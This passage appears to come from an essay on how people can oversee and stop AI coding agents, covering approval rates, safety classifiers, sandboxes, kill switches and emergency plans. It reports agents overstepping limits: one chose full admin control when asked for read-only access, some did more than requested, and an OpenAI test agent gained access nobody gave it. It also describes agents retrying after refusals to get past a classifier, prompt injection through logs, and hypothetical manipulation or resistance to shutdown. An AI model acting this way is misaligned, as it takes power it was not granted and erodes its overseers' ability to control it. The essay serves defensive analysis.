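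In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran the commands through its own classifier, a program that judges each action before the agent takes it, and the classifier blocked 89% of them.

| | Person refused | Person approved |
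|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic wants people to let Claude Code run for longer, so it benefits from this result. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and an engineer with a live database might have been more careful. The drop in refusals during a session is harder to dismiss. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, although some of those who got that far may have been the quickest to click.

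Many users stop reviewing the agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

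Reviewers may also lack the skill to judge what they approve. The Cipher Brief describes a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems and American "digital escorts" made the changes for them. The escorts often didn't understand the changes, so more time per request would not have helped them much.

### Asking less often

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them about something larger. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those users probably rejected a plan because they disliked its design, not because they saw danger in it. Approving a plan also leaves its individual steps unchecked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that they grew less careful as familiar requests accumulated. It suggests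 that each request should show whether the user could recover from the action, so that people know which requests deserve their time.

Another way to reduce the number of requests is a *sandbox*, a closed environment in which the agent can act freely because it can't reach anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. A sandbox works only if somebody has set it up correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

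A classifier can also handle most approvals, as Anthropic's has done by default for many users since August 2026. Anthropic compared real sessions flagged by its safety systems and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users could choose their own mode and a model did the grading.

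Classifiers also make mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked this one with synthetic examples, and it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic warns that the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when someone refuses a request, so they may get several chances. If each harmful attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 20% after three attempts and 77% after twenty. Claude Code limits the number of tries by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. It then relies on a person, who may be more alert after so many refusals.

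### Someone who can stop it

A faster response starts with an alert that wakes somebody up. Hugging Face set up such an alert after the July break-in. This costs money and disrupts sleep, and a responder who gets false alarms every night will start to ignore them. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that detection deserves priority because the other countermeasures depend on it. They cite research in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' chances, though they think no single method will be enough.

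The responder then needs permission to act, which a company can grant in advance. It could give the engineer on call standing authority to cut off any agent without phoning a manager, and promise not to fire them for an honest mistake. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called for something similar in a post on X on 10 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that he thinks an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Nadella wants companies to treat advanced models like powerful employees who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence.

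Nadella also wants the controls to be outside the model, so that a shutdown works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. The stop command that Summer Yue sent from her phone could work only if the model followed it.

Nine days after Nadella's post, Microsoft announced tools that assess the risk each agent poses and can block its changes, shut it down or require a person to intervene, according to Bishop (2026, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*). The principle is sound, even though Microsoft has a product to sell.

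Authority to stop an agent doesn't help if the people on call advise against using it, as OpenAI's did on 27 June. A rule to stop any test agent that gains access nobody gave it, and investigate afterwards, would have removed that choice.

A rehearsal tests whether the stop works. A drill in a quiet week would have lost a few hours of work, but it might have revealed the gap in OpenAI's records that left one model version running until 29 July.

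### Stopping the wrong thing

Software can also isolate an agent automatically when it crosses a limit, which removes the human delay entirely. The price is that it sometimes isolates an agent that was doing nothing wrong. The chance that an alert is real at which an automatic stop begins to pay for itself is

break-even chance = cost of a wrong stop / (cost of a wrong stop + loss a right stop prevents)

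Suppose a wrong shutdown costs $10,000 in lost work and a correct one prevents a loss of $1 million. A shutdown is worthwhile if the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. The company described earlier, whose monitoring software raised 100 false alarms for each real one, would break even, spending $1 million on wrong shutdowns to prevent a $1 million loss. If the software only paused the suspicious session, at a cost of $100 each time, the false alarms would cost $10,000 and the company would still prevent the $1 million loss.

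It therefore makes sense to automate the stops that would do little harm and leave the riskier ones to people. A company can pause an agent's session without human approval, but shutting down a hospital's network on a 1% suspicion could kill patients. Even a justified stop can do damage if it leaves a database half converted to a new format. An attacker who learns what triggers a stop might also set it off on purpose to shut down the company's services.

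Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies a different test to much larger emergencies, based on whether an AI system is deliberately resisting. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as many agents competing for the same resources faster than people can intervene, because breaking the connection between the agents ends the problem. If a system is deliberately resisting, he recommends planned steps of increasing severity that people authorise one at a time, because such a system would adapt to an automatic rule.

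The two are hard to tell apart in the first few minutes. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, and OpenAI and Hugging Face needed days to work out what they were dealing with. It seems better to make the first, minimally disruptive stop automatic in both cases, and to argue about intentions after the agent is cut off.

### AI on the defending side

Defensive software can investigate an alert in seconds at any hour, so an obvious way to respond to a fast agent is to use another one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that attackers may soon pursue thousands of targets at once, which would overwhelm human defenders no matter how quickly they handled each case.

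The best results so far come from artificial computer networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on several of these and found that they succeeded 41% to 100% of the time when nobody responded, and 0% to 55% of the time against AI defenders. In one scenario, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 fully contained the attack in 48 minutes and lost none of the 15 machines. In another, the attackers still got in, but they took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines. If harm doubles at a steady rate, making an attacker three times slower helps as much as responding in a third of the time.

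The research on planning a response is less impressive. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) tested an agent that turns logs and alerts into a series of actions. The agent produced effective plans 23% faster than leading language models and earlier methods. Because this compares one AI system with others, a company can learn little from it about how much faster the agent would be than its own staff.

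A defender can also break what it is supposed to protect. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) addressed this risk by accepting only actions from a list written in advance. The agents contained a simulated attack in 13 of 18 trials. In one other trial the agent decided to take no action, and in the remaining four the system rejected the agent's report because it failed a format check. The restriction therefore also prevented a response in more than a fifth of the trials.

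*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a different precaution, in which the system can check its account of the attack on an emulated copy of the network. But the check takes time during an emergency and helps only if the copy matches the real network.

Attackers can try to deceive a defensive agent through prompt injection, because the agent has to read logs and an intruder can write text that ends up in them. Attacker and defender may also run on the same model and overlook the same things. Under Nadella's rules, no model should check its own work, and audits shouldn't depend on the model under review. Using a different company's model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

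The people in charge then have two fast systems to supervise, and they would lose the benefit of the second if they had to approve each of its actions. The Cipher Brief proposes separating reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from uncontained ones. A defensive agent could block an account for an hour without asking but would need approval to wipe a server. That seems right, although an attacker might prefer to strike where the only effective response is one that needs approval.

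AI defence may do the most good before an attack, when defenders are under less time pressure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it used AI agents to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems and found some. The methods that took more human effort gave clearer and more usable results. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also lists strengthening systems among the main uses of AI for defenders. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, on its trials of advanced models, warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily carry over to real work. The same caution applies to the artificial networks above, where the defenders had no colleagues trying to work.

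### Making speed matter less

The recycle bin would have given the company thirty days to respond instead of three minutes. That would cover Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, but not the 122 days for espionage. Keeping everything for longer takes more storage, and privacy law may require a company to permanently delete some of it.

Backups also make other kinds of damage reversible, as long as the agent can't reach them. If it has permission to delete both the databases and their backups, deleting the backups takes only a few more seconds. Backups and similar measures don't help once a secret has leaked.

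Separating systems from each other makes an agent take longer to cause serious harm. Suppose an agent must get past several barriers one after another, and each takes an hour, with a 10% chance that somebody notices. One barrier gives the company an hour and a 10% chance of noticing in time, while five give it five hours and a 41% chance. But the barriers have to be independent, and OpenAI's test environments were not, because they shared a component.

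Narrow permissions make some actions impossible. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written at Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires. They prefer this to relying on predictions of how a model will behave, because researchers understand permissions much better than model behavior. They also warn that a future system might manipulate its users into granting it more permissions.

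Today's agents can get too much access even when no one manipulates them. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch. Narrow permissions still leave room for mistakes. Several people interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their assigned workspace but did more there than anyone had asked. The agent in the storage case may well have had a good reason to be able to delete files.

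Users also tend to widen permissions because narrow ones get in the way of their work. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told it not to ask again before running commands. A company that wants to keep permissions narrow has to make them convenient enough that its staff don't bypass them.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly for resilience because damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that people can keep control of the things they care about even without direct control of the AI. This is true for a company with good backups, but it is less reassuring when the harm is a leaked secret or a death, which can't be undone.

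### Emergency plans and their triggers

Most published plans for a loss-of-control emergency give more detail on who should prepare than on when to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

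Stix and colleagues want emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They distinguish three degrees of loss of control so that people don't treat every mishap as a catastrophe. These range from "deviation", which covers harm that is fairly easy to contain, to human extinction. Everything in the July incidents would probably count as deviation.

The mildest responses in Gruetzemacher's plan include automatic kill switches and isolating particular systems, and the most severe include shutting down power supplies. A power shutdown could cut off life-support equipment and food supplies. He wants governments to make essential services more resilient first, both to limit this harm and because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. He also points out that a shutdown only gives people more time, because the emergency starts again if dormant copies of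 a hostile system remain when the power comes back.

Some governments have begun to prepare. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, RAND runs exercises in which participants play senior officials recommending a response to an AI crisis. Such a meeting can deal with a problem that develops over weeks, but if the problem develops in minutes, officials would need to have chosen a response in advance and authorized someone to carry it out.

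Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to include a "stop" button or something similar that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that this assumes a degree of control that is hard to achieve with agents. Someone has to specify in advance what triggers a kill switch, but agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. Some actions also leave no safe state to roll back to. They add that makers must design for oversight, but the companies that use the systems have no clear duty to put those measures into practice. Many agents don't count as high-risk, and for those that do, the EU has postponed the obligations to December 2027 or August 2028.

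The objection about triggers is strong against a switch that has to recognise a particular kind of misbehaviour, but weaker against a limit on effects. Someone writing a rule that stops any program after ten deletions does not have to predict why a program might delete things, and the rule would have worked as well against a typing error as against a rogue agent. They do still have to think of counting deletions. A button that a person presses needs no trigger written in advance, but it depends on that person noticing the problem in time.
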